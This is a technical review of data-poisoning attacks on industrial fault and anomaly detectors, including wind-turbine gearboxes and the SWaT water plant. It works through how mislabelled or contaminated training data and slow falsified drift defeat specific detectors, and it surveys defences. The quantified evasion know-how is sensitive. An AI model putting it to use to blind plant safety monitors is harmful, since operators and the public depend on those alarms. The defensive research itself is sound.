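In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the measurements and leaves the correct labels in place. Suppose an attacker changes the readings in 41 records from healthy gearboxes to resemble early bearing wear. The training set then contains 41 records with that pattern labelled healthy and 40 labelled worn, so a model that follows the majority again misses the fault. This takes about twice as many altered records as relabelling, because changing a label adds a healthy record to the pattern and removes a worn one, while altering a measurement only adds a healthy one.

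Someone who compared the labels with the inspection reports would find no disagreement, because the gearboxes were healthy. *SAGE* (2026) calls clean-label attacks stealthier because they pass inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) proposed attacks in which even an expert would consider the poisoned examples correctly labelled. An attacker without access to the labelling process could place such images online and wait for a program to collect them.

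The gearbox version above is cruder. A vibration analyst examining the 41 altered records would question why gearboxes labelled healthy had the signature of a damaged bearing, though a reviewer who read only the work orders would accept them.

### False dates in remaining-life data

A single wrong label can shift the prediction of a remaining-life regression even when it is too outnumbered to change a majority vote. Such models often minimise squared error, so their prediction for a group of similar records is the average of the labels. Suppose ten bearings all looked alike 20 days before crews replaced them. If someone enters one of the replacement dates 200 days late, that bearing's label becomes 220 days and the average rises from 20 to 40. An alarm set to sound at 30 days or less would then not sound. Training on absolute error would help, because the model would then predict the median,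 which is still 20 days.

Editing labels one at a time would be easy to catch, because the labels in one history should count down by one each day. A false replacement date keeps the countdown intact but leaves a trace in plant data, because for 200 days after the real replacement, the readings come from a new bearing while the labels count down to zero.

Measurements of how much poisoning harms regression come mainly from fields other than industrial equipment. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of poisoning linear regression and used data on health care, loans and property. One of its attacks required little knowledge of the training process. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, found that inserting 2% poisoned samples raised the mean squared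 error of a medical model to 150%. If that means 150% of its original value, the typical error grew by about 22%. *ConfGuard* (2026) reviews several attacks on models that predict equipment's remaining life, including one on NASA's aircraft-engine data, but these attacks alter the readings given to a trained model rather than its training labels.

### Which studies changed the training data

Researchers use "adversarial attack" for both poisoning and evasion, so readers often cannot tell from a study's title which one was tested. Tusher and colleagues tested evasion. They trained models on clean SCADA data from a 3-megawatt offshore turbine to predict faults 30 minutes ahead, then falsified wind-speed readings in 40% of the test data. Recall fell by up to 28%. They added altered readings to the training set only as a defence, to teach the models to cope with them.

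Habibollahi Najaf Abadi (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities*, also altered only the inputs to already trained models, here for motor bearings that researchers had deliberately damaged in a laboratory.

Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues (2025) tested both random and chosen label flips in *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems*. The models were built to detect cyberattacks, not wear, in a simulated plant that adds chlorine to drinking water. The researchers flipped up to 70% of the training labels, either at random or by choosing the records farthest from the model's boundary. As in the gearbox example, random flips had little effect until about half the labels were wrong. Chosen flips did damage at lower percentages and reduced recall more than accuracy, so the models missed more attacks.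 This agrees with older work described in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, in which chosen flips poisoned even classifiers trained to be robust.

One of the study's counts may be wrong. Moradpoor and colleagues report that, after random flipping, one model caught no attack events and mistook 11,993 of them for harmless ones. A model that caught none would have missed all 12,007 attack events in the test set, and 11,993 is the number of harmless events. Someone may have read the wrong row of the results, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the count.

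| Study | Equipment | What the researchers altered | Share altered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rombach and colleagues | Simulated air-handling unit | Training labels, at random | 10% to 40% | Accuracy fell from 94% to between 90% and 63%; miss rate not given |
| *Deep Fault Diagnosis for Rotating Machinery with Scarce Labeled Samples* | Rotating machinery | Training labels, at random | 12.5% | Accuracy fell from 97% to 92.6%; miss rate not given |
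| Moradpoor and colleagues | Simulated water plant (cyberattacks) | Training labels, at random or chosen; live inputs in separate tests | 0% to 70% of labels | Chosen flips raised the miss rate before half the labels were wrong |
| Tusher and colleagues | Offshore wind turbine | Live inputs only | 40% of test data | Recall fell by up to 28% |
| Habibollahi Najaf Abadi | Laboratory motor bearings | Live inputs only | All records in the attacked test set | F1 of one model fell from 1.00 to 0.83 |

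None of these five studies relabelled a single fault type and measured how often the model then missed it, although the bearing example suggests that this would be the most efficient attack. The "chosen" flips in the water study came closest, but the researchers picked them by distance from the boundary, not by kind of attack. Ozbek and colleagues note that corrupted training data in industrial detectors has received much less direct study than evasion. Until someone tests this on real fault data, the claim that 0.21% of labels could hide a fault depends on the example's assumptions.

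### Errors that maintenance records already contain

Anyone looking for deliberate label changes has to find them among ordinary mistakes. In *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reread 16,316 work orders from about nine years of maintenance on 280 turbines. The model gave 24.5% of the orders a different maintenance type from the recorded one, but it also made mistakes, so this is not the error rate of the records. When the lead author checked a sample, the text supported only 64.9% of the changes from one named type to another, which suggests that about 14% of all the orders had the wrong type. Some of those reflect only different definitions, because the study used six types and the orders had all been recorded as either "corrective" or "predictive".

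Many orders moved from "corrective" to routine servicing or inspection, so an operator who labelled a machine worn whenever a corrective order existed would label some healthy machines worn. The opposite mistake hides faults. For example, a crew might replace a worn bearing during a routine service and record only the service. The study could not find such cases because it left out orders recorded as routine, so the 14% is not an estimate of how often worn equipment gets a healthy label.

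The codes that record which part of the turbine a crew worked on were more reliable. An audit of 13,960 of them led to 587 changes, or 4.2%, although another 1,251 orders had no code. In one case, someone had filed the replacement of worn brake pads under hydraulic systems.

Replacement dates can also be wrong. The language model labelled 101 orders "Replace gearbox", which seemed high compared with the operator's experience. On a closer reading, 48 were the main account of a replacement and 34 were further or possibly duplicate accounts. Nine described a replacement that someone had only planned or suggested, and the other ten were administrative or unclear. A remaining-life model trained on one of those nine dates might count down to a day when no gearbox was replaced.

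Even careful people disagree about labels. Malyi and colleagues cite a study in which two organisations classified the same wind-turbine reports, and for some parts one organisation's failure rate was 3.5 times the other's. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Algorithms for Bearing Fault Diagnostics* (2019) adds that accurate labels are especially hard to obtain for faults that develop naturally rather than being made in a laboratory. Automatic rules can also produce wrong labels. Rombach and colleagues give the example of treating a system as healthy for a fixed period after maintenance, which mislabels it whenever the repair did not work.

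The 4.2% error rate in the part codes is 20 times the 0.21% of labels changed in the bearing example, so an operator could not notice that attack by watching the overall error rate. The error rate within each fault type is more informative. If 14% of labels were wrong at random, about five or six of the 40 early-bearing records would be mislabelled, and 21 would be almost impossible. But label errors are not independent, because one work order can set the label for weeks of records. Operators should therefore count how many separate work orders each fault type depends on. If 21 of the 40 records came from the same bearing, a single false "no fault found" would be enough to hide the fault.

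## When fault data is mixed into the record of normal operation

A normal-behaviour model is trained on a baseline, a set of records chosen as healthy. It has no fault labels to change, but readings from a worn gearbox can still end up in the baseline. The model may then fail to flag the same wear later.

Operators use these models anyway because faults are rare. *CARE to Compare* (2024), a public dataset for comparing wind-turbine fault detectors, covers 89 years of operation across 36 turbines but has only 44 labelled periods that led to faults. That is about one for every two years of operation, counting bearing faults together with all others. Kuroyanagi, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), who detect faults in machines such as fans, pumps and valves by sound in *Serial-OE*, note that machines can fail in many ways and that breaking them on purpose to collect examples is expensive. Normal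 data costs less to collect, and a model trained on it may detect a kind of fault that nobody has recorded.

### How worn machines get into the healthy data

Data from real machines does not show which records are healthy, so operators need a rule for choosing them. In *Overview of normal behavior modeling approaches for SCADA-based wind turbine condition monitoring* (2023), Chesterman, Verstraeten and colleagues discard data from the four months before each failure and the month after it. For most of their experiments, they then train on roughly the first six months of each turbine's remaining data.

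The rule depends on maintenance logs, which Chesterman and colleagues say can omit events or give imprecise dates. If the log omits an early failure, the four months of data before it stay in the training set. On a farm where five turbines each supply six months of data, those four months would make up 13% of the training set, though the gearbox may not have been worn for all of that time.

*Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) uses a cruder rule. It treats the first 85% of a turbofan engine's life as normal, and describes this split as only a heuristic. If an engine began to degrade after 70% of its life, about 18% of its "normal" records would date from after the degradation began.

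Research datasets have the same problem. *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026) reports that 122 of the 259 files in the YAHOO benchmark, which is not about industrial equipment, contain anomalies in the part meant for training. An operator usually cannot tell how much of a baseline is contaminated. Many methods for coping with contamination need that number, but Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), consider it practically impossible to estimate accurately when conditions keep changing.

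### An alarm that rises with the fault

Suppose a healthy gearbox's oil averages 60°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, and a worn gearbox's oil averages 72°C with the same spread. The operator sets the alarm threshold three standard deviations above the baseline mean. With clean data, the threshold is 66°C, and almost every reading from the worn gearbox exceeds it.

If a share *f* of the baseline comes from worn gearboxes, then

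mean = 60 + 12*f*

standard deviation = √(4 + 144*f*(1 − *f*)).

The 12 is the gap between the two average temperatures, and 144 is its square. The last column of the table shows an alternative alarm, explained below.

| Worn records in the baseline | Mean | Standard deviation | Alarm | Worn readings missed | Alarm based on the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0°C | 2.0 | 66.0°C | 0.1% | 66.0°C |
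| 1% | 60.1°C | 2.3 | 67.1°C | 0.7% | 66.1°C |
| 5% | 60.6°C | 3.3 | 70.5°C | 22% | 66.5°C |
| 8% | 61.0°C | 3.8 | 72.4°C | 58% | 66.9°C |
| 10% | 61.2°C | 4.1 | 73.6°C | 78% | 67.1°C |

The alarm still catches a typical worn reading of 72°C at 5% contamination, but misses it at 8%. At 8%, the mean has risen by only one degree, but the standard deviation, which the alarm formula multiplies by three, has nearly doubled. The alarm threshold reaches 72°C when 7.3% of the records are from worn gearboxes, which is about 13 days in a six-month baseline.

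At 8% contamination, 42% of readings from worn equipment would still set off the alarm, so an operator who responded to every alarm would soon notice the fault. But the turbofan study's detector reports a fault only after five high readings in a row. If successive readings vary independently, the chance that a given five in a row all exceed the alarm threshold falls from 99% with a clean baseline to about 1%.

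Milder faults are easier to hide. For a worn gearbox that averages 68°C, 4.1% contamination is enough to lift the alarm threshold above that average. Hotter faults take more, but records of that fault never need to make up more than 10% of the baseline, because hotter records also increase the standard deviation, which raises the alarm threshold.

The alternative alarm replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the readings from their median. Multiplying this deviation by 1.48 makes it match the standard deviation for clean, bell-shaped data. A few very hot records barely affect either median, so the alarm stays near 67°C at 10% contamination and misses fewer than 1% of worn readings. Robust statistics like these are one defence against poisoning.

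Another remedy in this example is to set the alarm threshold using a few fault records known to be genuine. Contamination has raised the threshold, but worn gearboxes still show higher temperatures than healthy ones, so a threshold of 67°C would separate them as well as before.

### Why five records can be enough

Some detectors have no such remedy, because contamination changes the scores themselves. Suppose a detector scores each reading by its distance from the fifth-nearest record in the training data. The hottest healthy records are at about 67°C, so a new reading of 72°C gets a score of about 5. If the training data contains four fault records within half a degree of 72°C, the fifth-nearest record is still healthy and the score is still about 5. But if it contains five, the score drops to 0.5 or less, which is as low as a healthy reading might score.

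The size of the baseline makes no difference here. Five records are 0.02% of a six-month baseline of 26,000, while it would take about 1,900 worn records to make the alarm based on the mean miss the same fault. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a Purdue University dissertation, therefore measures the weakness of several detectors by the smallest number of poisoned records that would defeat each one. Real detectors compare many signals at once, so the five records must resemble the new fault in all of them. Consecutive readings from one failing bearing might be similar enough.

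Other detectors that rely on neighbours have a similar weakness. The local outlier factor compares the density of data around a reading with the density around its neighbours, so a new fault can look normal if it falls within a group of fault records. An angle-based detector uses the directions in which other records lie. These directions are similar for an isolated reading but vary widely for a reading inside a group, so a group of fault records can also make a new fault look normal to this detector.

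*COMET* (2026) describes a detector that averages the distances to several neighbours, and says this limits the effect of a few bad records. It does if the average covers many more neighbours than there are bad records. With only five neighbours in the gearbox example, averaging would do worse than using the fifth-nearest distance alone, because four fault records would cut the average from 5 to 1.4 but leave the fifth-nearest distance at 5. Averaging over 100 neighbours would make the detector much harder to fool, though it might also fail to recognise a rare but healthy way of running the machine as normal.

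*COMET* reports that its detector remained robust on four of five datasets when up to 25% of the training data was contaminated. But the researchers created the contamination artificially, for example by moving some signals three standard deviations from their average, so it may not have resembled the anomalies in the test data. This matters because, as *IMPACT* (2026) explains, a model trained on contaminated data mistakes test anomalies for normal data when they resemble the contaminating anomalies.

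An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and rebuilds each reading, should rebuild faults badly because it is trained only on normal data. If the training data includes faults, the network is trained to rebuild those too. Kuroyanagi and colleagues say this is why fault data degrades such detectors, and Masakuna and colleagues add that large networks can easily memorise the anomalies.

### ANTIDOTE and the direction of normal variation

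Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which data varies most. Suppose a gearbox's oil temperature and power output rise together as the wind picks up, so their readings lie close to a sloping line on a graph. PCA learns that line, and the detector scores each new reading by its distance from it. A reading on the line therefore scores zero even if it is far from all the normal readings. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) includes a proof that such points exist at any distance from the normal data, so PCA can miss extreme faults even with clean training data. Someone who adds records spread out in the direction of a particular fault can also turn the line towards it, so that the fault scores lower.

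Rubinstein and colleagues did this to a detector of attacks on computer networks in their 2009 work on ANTIDOTE. Nelson, a co-author, gives a full account in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010). The traffic came from Abilene, a US network with 12 nodes and 144 routes between them. The detector learned from one week of traffic and then looked for sudden floods of data in the next week's traffic.

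The simulated attacker sent junk traffic, called chaff, along the route it planned to flood later, and added more when the link was already busy. This increased the variation along that route, so PCA treated large swings there as normal. Chaff that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10% increased the miss rate from 3.67% to 28%. An attacker who knew the present and future traffic on every link could raise it to 38%, although Nelson considers that much knowledge impossible in practice. An attacker can also add chaff gradually over several rounds of retraining.

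The researchers' replacement detector, ANTIDOTE, looks for directions with a large median absolute deviation and sets its alarm threshold using robust statistics. It missed about half as many attacks as ordinary PCA at the same level of chaff, and performed almost as well as PCA on clean data.

### Eleven detectors on one water-treatment plant

The August 2026 benchmark by Ozbek and colleagues also tests how well its eleven cyberattack detectors perform when their training data is contaminated. The main dataset comes from the Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) testbed. After cleaning, it had 449,919 readings of 44 signals, and 12% of the readings were taken during attacks.

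The researchers contaminated the normal training data in three ways. Random injection added attack readings chosen at random. Similarity-targeted injection added the attack readings closest to the average normal reading, which should be harder to notice. Feature noise added small random errors to some of the normal readings. With each method, they added or altered as many readings as made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set (1% was about 2,800 readings). They ran every combination three times, which made 396 contaminated runs.

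| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | Clean miss rate | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in rebuilding 30 consecutive readings | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Crowding compared with 20 neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Angle-based | Variation in angles to 10 neighbours | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one reading | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
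| Nearest neighbour | Distance to the fifth-nearest record | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| PCA | Distance from the main directions of variation | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Histogram | How rare each signal's value is | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based | Distance from large groups of records | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
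| Isolation forest | Number of random cuts needed to isolate a reading | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
| Robust covariance | Distance from a trimmed centre | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

Four of the five best detectors on clean data lost about half or more of their F1 at 1% random injection. The LSTM autoencoder, a neural network that works on sequences, fell from 0.881 to about 0.440. The angle-based detector fell from 0.874 to about 0.305, the local outlier factor from 0.876 to 0.398, and the nearest-neighbour detector from 0.848 to 0.335. For comparison, raising an alarm at every reading would give an F1 of 0.22 on this data. The ordinary autoencoder declined more gradually, to 0.566 at 10%.

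Each of the three neighbour-based detectors missed more than about 70% of attack readings in at least one contaminated setting. The miss rate can understate the damage because Ozbek and colleagues reset each threshold to maximise F1, and a damaged detector can miss fewer readings by raising more false alarms.

Random injection usually did more harm than similarity-targeted injection at low levels, probably because the random readings covered more kinds of attack. Targeted injection badly degraded the neighbour-based detectors only at higher levels, especially 10%. A detector that resisted one method did not necessarily resist the other. The researchers chose the final design of both neural networks partly for its performance under 10% targeted injection, yet 1% random injection still halved the LSTM autoencoder's F1.

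The support vector machine, PCA, histogram and isolation forest changed little. These detectors summarise the data more broadly, so a small group of records has less influence. For example, the histogram detector divides each signal's range into ten bins and treats values in nearly empty bins as unusual. If contamination puts 1% of the records in an empty bin, the detector still treats those values as unusual. Each tree in the isolation forest uses only 256 records, including an average of two or three attack readings at 1% contamination.

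But these four stable detectors already missed between 29% and 42% of attack readings on clean data. The isolation forest's F1 score did not fall in any of the tests, but its miss rate on clean data was the highest of all eleven detectors. Contamination has little effect on the detection of attacks that a detector already misses.

#### How far to trust the stable group

In the gearbox example, an operator with clean labelled readings, like those used to set the benchmark's thresholds, could put the alarm back at 67°C and remove all the harm from contamination. The benchmark therefore shows which detectors still rank attacks above normal readings, but not how often they would miss attacks in a plant that sets its alarms from the contaminated baseline.

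This partly explains why PCA seems stable here when the ANTIDOTE researchers could make it miss far more attacks, since their detector took its threshold from the poisoned traffic. But Nelson also tested the poisoned PCA detector at every possible threshold, and with 20% chaff it did little better than guessing. The other difference is that the ANTIDOTE attacker designed the chaff to turn PCA towards a chosen target, whereas none of the methods in the 2026 benchmark adapts to the detector. PCA's small loss of 0.045 therefore suggests that it tolerates contamination that isn't tailored to it, but doesn't show whether it would resist a skilled attacker.

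The feature-noise result is weaker still, because the random errors had a standard deviation only 15% as large as each signal's. In the gearbox example that is 0.3 degrees, and adding errors of that size to 10% of the baseline data would raise the alarm threshold by less than a hundredth of a degree. A sensor that read several degrees too high for weeks would be a much harder test.

In other ways the benchmark may exaggerate the danger. For all but the LSTM autoencoder, the researchers split readings at random between training and testing, so readings taken moments apart in the same attack could end up in both sets. A neighbour-based detector then has near-copies of the test attacks in its training data. Readings from a bearing that fails next year will probably be less similar to those from the faulty bearing in the baseline. The LSTM autoencoder had a separate test period, but its contaminating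 readings were a random sample of the whole attack record, so some probably also appeared in its test data.

The researchers also tuned some detectors much more than others and used a single dataset. They present their results as a comparison of particular configurations, not a ranking of whole families of detectors. The nearest-neighbour detector might have tolerated more fault data in its training set with 50 neighbours instead of five.

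Given those limits, Ozbek and colleagues favour PCA and the support vector machine as a balance between accuracy, robustness and cost. The right choice depends on how likely the baseline is to be contaminated. The local outlier factor missed 14% of attack readings when trained on clean data and about 70% in a bad case of contamination. If PCA misses 31% whether or not the baseline is contaminated, it misses fewer on average than the local outlier factor only when the chance of such contamination is above about 30%. The local outlier factor might therefore be a reasonable choice for an operator who has checked the baseline against inspection reports, but less so for one who relied on an incomplete maintenance log. The same calculation for a gearbox needs miss rates measured on gearbox faults, because wear develops over months and may be harder to distinguish from normal data than an attack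 on a water plant.

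## When a detector keeps retraining on new data

Operators often retrain a fault detector every few weeks or months, because its model of normal running goes out of date. *Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance* (Martinez, Viles and Cabrejas, 2021) lists recalibrated sensors, replaced parts and wear as typical causes. A recalibration or a new part is a good reason to update the model, but the model is supposed to detect wear.

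Such changes are common. Letzgus (2020), in *Change-point detection in wind turbine SCADA data for robust condition monitoring*, examined 600 signals from 33 turbines over about two and a half years and marked each point where a signal's behaviour changed. A third of all the signals, and more than half of the gearbox signals, changed at least once. One gearbox bearing ran noticeably hotter after a maintenance crew replaced a cooling fluid. A model trained before that visit would have kept comparing the bearing's temperature with a lower one that was no longer normal.

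A common safeguard is to retrain only on data that raised no alarm. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, assume this rule in their poisoning tests and call it reasonable because drift is gradual. But Letzgus found that gradual changes in turbine signals almost always come from faults, while abrupt ones can come from faults or maintenance. A rule that lets in slow changes and keeps out sudden ones may therefore teach a gearbox detector to treat wear as normal, while excluding the data that follows a repair.

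### A baseline that follows the wear

Suppose nobody tampers with the data, but a gearbox begins to wear and its average oil temperature rises by 0.5°C a month. The detector compares each month's average with a baseline and raises an alarm if the difference is more than 3°C. The table shows this difference for a baseline frozen before the wear began and for two that the operator recalculates every month, one as the average of the previous three months and the other as the average of the previous twelve.

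| Month of wear | Rise since healthy | Above frozen baseline | Above three-month baseline | Above twelve-month baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5°C | 1.5°C | 1.0°C | 1.4°C |
| 7 | 3.5°C | 3.5°C (alarm) | 1.0°C | 2.6°C |
| 10 | 5.0°C | 5.0°C (alarm) | 1.0°C | 3.1°C (alarm) |
| 12 | 6.0°C | 6.0°C (alarm) | 1.0°C | 3.25°C (alarm) |

The detector with the frozen baseline raises an alarm in month seven. The three-month baseline lags the temperature by only 1°C, so the detector that uses it never raises an alarm, however hot the gearbox gets. After two years the oil is 12°C hotter than when the gearbox was healthy, and the baseline has risen by 11°C. The rule about alarms makes no difference, because this detector never raises one.

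The twelve-month baseline lags by 3.25°C once the wear has lasted a year, if the operator keeps refitting it. That is enough for an alarm, which comes in month ten, but only just. For a steady rise of *s* degrees a month and a window of *w* months, the lag settles at

*s*(*w* + 1) / 2.

A twelve-month window is the shortest that catches this fault, because an eleven-month window gives a lag of exactly 3°C and the alarm needs more than that. If the temperature rose by 0.4°C a month instead, the twelve-month lag would be 2.6°C and the alarm would never sound. The frozen baseline would still catch the fault in month eight.

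Excluding alarm-raising readings from the training data can still let in a slow fault without anyone's approval, and it can also block a legitimate change. If a new cooling fluid raises the normal temperature by 4°C overnight, every later reading raises an alarm, so none of them enters the training data and the baseline doesn't adjust until someone approves the new temperature.

### How fast a deliberate drift can go

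Wear may speed up enough to set off the alarm, but someone who falsifies the readings can keep the rise slow enough to avoid it. By the same formula, a detector with the three-month baseline will not flag a steady rise of up to 1.5°C a month. At that rate, it would accept a reading 12°C above healthy after eight months. With the twelve-month baseline, the limit is 0.46°C a month, and reaching the same point would take 26 months. A detector with a frozen baseline would never accept a reading that high.

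Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out the theory for a detector of network attacks that is almost as simple. It raises an alarm when a new point lies further than a distance *r* from the average of its training data. The attacker can add new points but cannot change old ones. Let *n* be the original number of training points, *i* the number the attacker adds, and *D* the distance the average moves, measured in multiples of *r*. If the detector keeps all its old data, then

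*D* ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*).

If it keeps only *n* points and discards old data as new data arrives, then *D* = *i*/*n*.

In the gearbox example *r* is 3°C, so accepting a reading 12°C above healthy means moving the average by 9°C, or *D* = 3. This takes 3*n* false readings if the detector keeps a fixed amount of data, and at least 19*n* if it keeps everything. If *n* is six months of data and every new reading is false, that is 18 months in the first case and at least nine and a half years in the second. The formula assumes that new data dilutes the old average instead of replacing the oldest month, so these times are somewhat longer than they would be with a sliding window. Kloft and Laskov acknowledge a drawback of keeping everything, which is that the detector becomes just as slow to learn about real changes.

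They found a much stronger limit when the attacker controls only some of the new data. If that share is ν, the expected shift in the average is at most ν/(1 − ν), even if the attack goes on forever. For example, if 20 identical turbines share one baseline and someone falsifies the readings from one of them, the share is 5% and the baseline moves by at most 0.16°C on average. Moving it by 9°C would require false readings from 15 of the 20 turbines. The limit assumes that the other turbines stay healthy. It doesn't protect a baseline fitted to a single machine, because one false sensor then supplies all the data for its signal.

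An attacker needs far less poison to hide an event that already looks fairly normal. When Kloft and Laskov tested 20 kinds of attack on a detector trained on 250 real web requests, the number of requests the attacker had to replace was never more than 35% of the original training set.

### What the attacker has to solve

Real detectors follow many signals at once, so an attacker cannot simply push an average upwards. In December 2020, Kravchik and colleagues wrote the attacker's task as one optimisation problem inside another. Let *T* be the existing training data, *P* the data the attacker adds, *A* the target event, meaning the readings the attacker wants the detector to accept, and *V* a set of normal readings for checking. The attacker chooses *P* to

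minimise *L*(*A*, *ŵ*),

where *ŵ* are the model's internal numbers after it has trained on *T* and *P* together, and where

*g*(*P*, *ŵ*) ≤ τ and *g*(*V*, *ŵ*) ≤ τ.

*L* is the retrained model's error on the target event, and *g* is the score that the alarm rule compares with the threshold τ. The attacker looks for data that makes the retrained model accept the target event, while neither the added data nor normal data raises an alarm.

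The attack is difficult because the attacker needs a particular *ŵ* but can influence it only by choosing *P* and letting the model train. Testing each candidate *P* means retraining the model. The condition on normal data makes the attack harder still, because a model altered too much to accept the target event starts to raise alarms during normal operation.

### From resilient to poisoned in ten months

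The two papers from 2020 reached nearly opposite conclusions about this attack. Both tested an autoencoder on data from the SWaT water-treatment testbed, with an attacker who falsifies one sensor that feeds both the controller and the detector. The detectors were meant to catch cyberattacks rather than equipment wear.

In February, Kravchik and Shabtai reported that the detector withstood all ten relevant attacks. Four succeeded when the researchers made the false readings smaller, though one of those four was so small that the detector missed it even without poisoning. Adding two related signals to the model stopped three of the four, and halving the threshold stopped the fourth.

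In December, Kravchik and colleagues poisoned a detector so that it missed most of the seven attacks they tested. The simpler of their two search methods worked for all seven attacks when the model processed two readings at a time, and for six when it processed 10, 20 or 30.

| | February 2020 | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Ten, on level, flow and pressure sensors | Seven of the ten, all on water-level sensors |
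| False readings | Taken from the testbed's attack recordings, often far outside the training range | Re-created by altering normal training data, with changes no larger than the sensor's normal range |
| Signals in the model | Two, or four in some tests | Three or four |
| Readings processed together | 2 | 2, 10, 20 or 30 |
| Threshold | 0.2, with one test at 0.1 | 0.2, or 0.1 for three of the attacks |

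The number of signals does not explain the change. For two of the attacks, both papers used the same four signals, the same threshold and the same two-reading sequences. In February poisoning failed even after the researchers had shrunk the false readings, and in December it took one or two poisoned samples. (A sample here is a whole stretch of readings, not a single one.)

The most likely explanation is how the researchers produced the target events. In one of the February recordings, the false water level was 1.814 on a scale where the highest level in training was 1. The researchers also did not know what the sensors would have shown without the attack, so they had no normal starting point from which to lead the model towards the attack. In December they avoided both problems by applying the same kind of change to ordinary training data. In the later paper they also trained the model to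 a smaller error and limited its output range, and no experiment varied these factors one at a time.

The December result is more useful to an operator, because a real attacker can design an event that the model can learn instead of relying on one that somebody else recorded. The February result shows that extreme events are hard to hide, which offers some reassurance about extreme faults but not about milder ones such as early bearing wear.

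### Tighter thresholds, longer sequences and a second detector

The December detector's threshold of 0.2 was higher than necessary. Normal readings covered a range of 1.0, so the detector did not flag errors of up to a fifth of a sensor's normal range. The researchers found that they could have lowered the threshold to 0.05 without causing false alarms on the SWaT data.

With an alarm threshold of 0.2, two attacks that changed the water level gradually needed only one or two poisoned samples, however many readings the model processed together. With a threshold of 0.1, one of these attacks failed whenever the model processed ten or more readings together. The reason is the same as in the gearbox example, where halving the alarm margin from 3°C to 1.5°C would halve the fastest drift that the baseline could follow without triggering an alarm.

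Longer sequences also made the model harder to poison, because each false reading has to be consistent with more of the readings around it. With the simpler search method, one attack needed a single poisoned sample against a model that processed two readings at a time, and 15 against a model that processed 30. Detection was only slightly worse with longer sequences, as the average F1 score for detecting all the SWaT attacks was 0.846 for single readings and between 0.824 and 0.831 for sequences of 10 to 40.

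Kravchik and colleagues also ran two detectors side by side, one using sequences of 2 readings and the other sequences of 22, and raised an alarm if either detected an anomaly. They tested this only on synthetic signals, which were noisy sine waves. For the larger of two target events, poisoning took 8 samples against the short-sequence detector alone, 5 against the long-sequence detector alone, and 62 against both together. For the smaller event, the numbers were 5, 3 and 12.

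The original training set was only as long as ten samples, so 62 samples contain more than six times as much data. An attack that long gives people many more chances to notice it. But the attack still succeeded, and the researchers tested only one pair of detectors. The benefit of using two detectors probably also depends on both checking new data before either trains on it. In later tests without this check, poison designed for two-reading sequences also worked against a model that used sequences of 22 readings.

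### Would this work in a real plant?

Both 2020 papers assume the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its internal numbers and when it retrains. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) relaxed part of this assumption in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*. Using synthetic signals, they calculated poison for one model and then used it on another.

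Changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers during training, gave only partial protection. The paper reports that the poison also worked in 40% of cases with one alternative optimiser and 28% with another. However, its detailed results list 16 successes against the original model, of which 13 and 9 also worked with the alternatives, so the rates appear to be 81% and 56%. Changing the type of neural network worked much better. Poison made for the autoencoder did not hide the event from a convolutional network in any of the 70 settings, although it reduced that network's error by a similar amount. A second detector of a different type may therefore be better than a second autoencoder.

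The amount of poisoned data an attack needs is not a reliable obstacle. On the SWaT data, one sample was often enough. The 2022 study added data from two water-distribution systems, one simulated and one a physical testbed, and a single sample sometimes worked there too. On synthetic signals, many attacks needed several times as much data as the original training set, which Kravchik and colleagues took as a sign of "a certain inherent robustness". Over the time needed to add that much data, normal drift could also undo the poisoning.

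Computing time is not much of an obstacle either. Each step of the search took 28 to 84 seconds on a rented server, and the search was limited to 300 steps, so a full search could take up to about seven hours. The researchers consider this too slow for poisoning in real time, but it is fast enough to poison a detector that retrains once a month.

A running plant is harder to deal with than recorded data because its controllers react to false readings. The 2022 study therefore used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant with 41 measurements and 20 control loops. In each of the study's four target events, falsifying one sensor caused a problem elsewhere in the plant that later shut it down.

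All four succeeded, with 4 to 11 poisoned samples. Poisoning removed every alert for three of the events. For the fourth, it reduced the alerts from 349 to 71, and the remaining alerts came immediately before the shutdown, too late to be useful.

Poisoning the detector on a simulated plant took much more work than on recorded data. The controllers' reactions changed other signals, which could reveal the attack, and the poison sometimes caused the plant to shut down too early. The researchers had to train extra models to predict both effects, using hundreds to thousands of simulated attacks for each event. They could repeat the experiment whenever the simulated plant shut down, but an intruder in a real plant could not. One of their two search methods was too erratic to use on the simulator.

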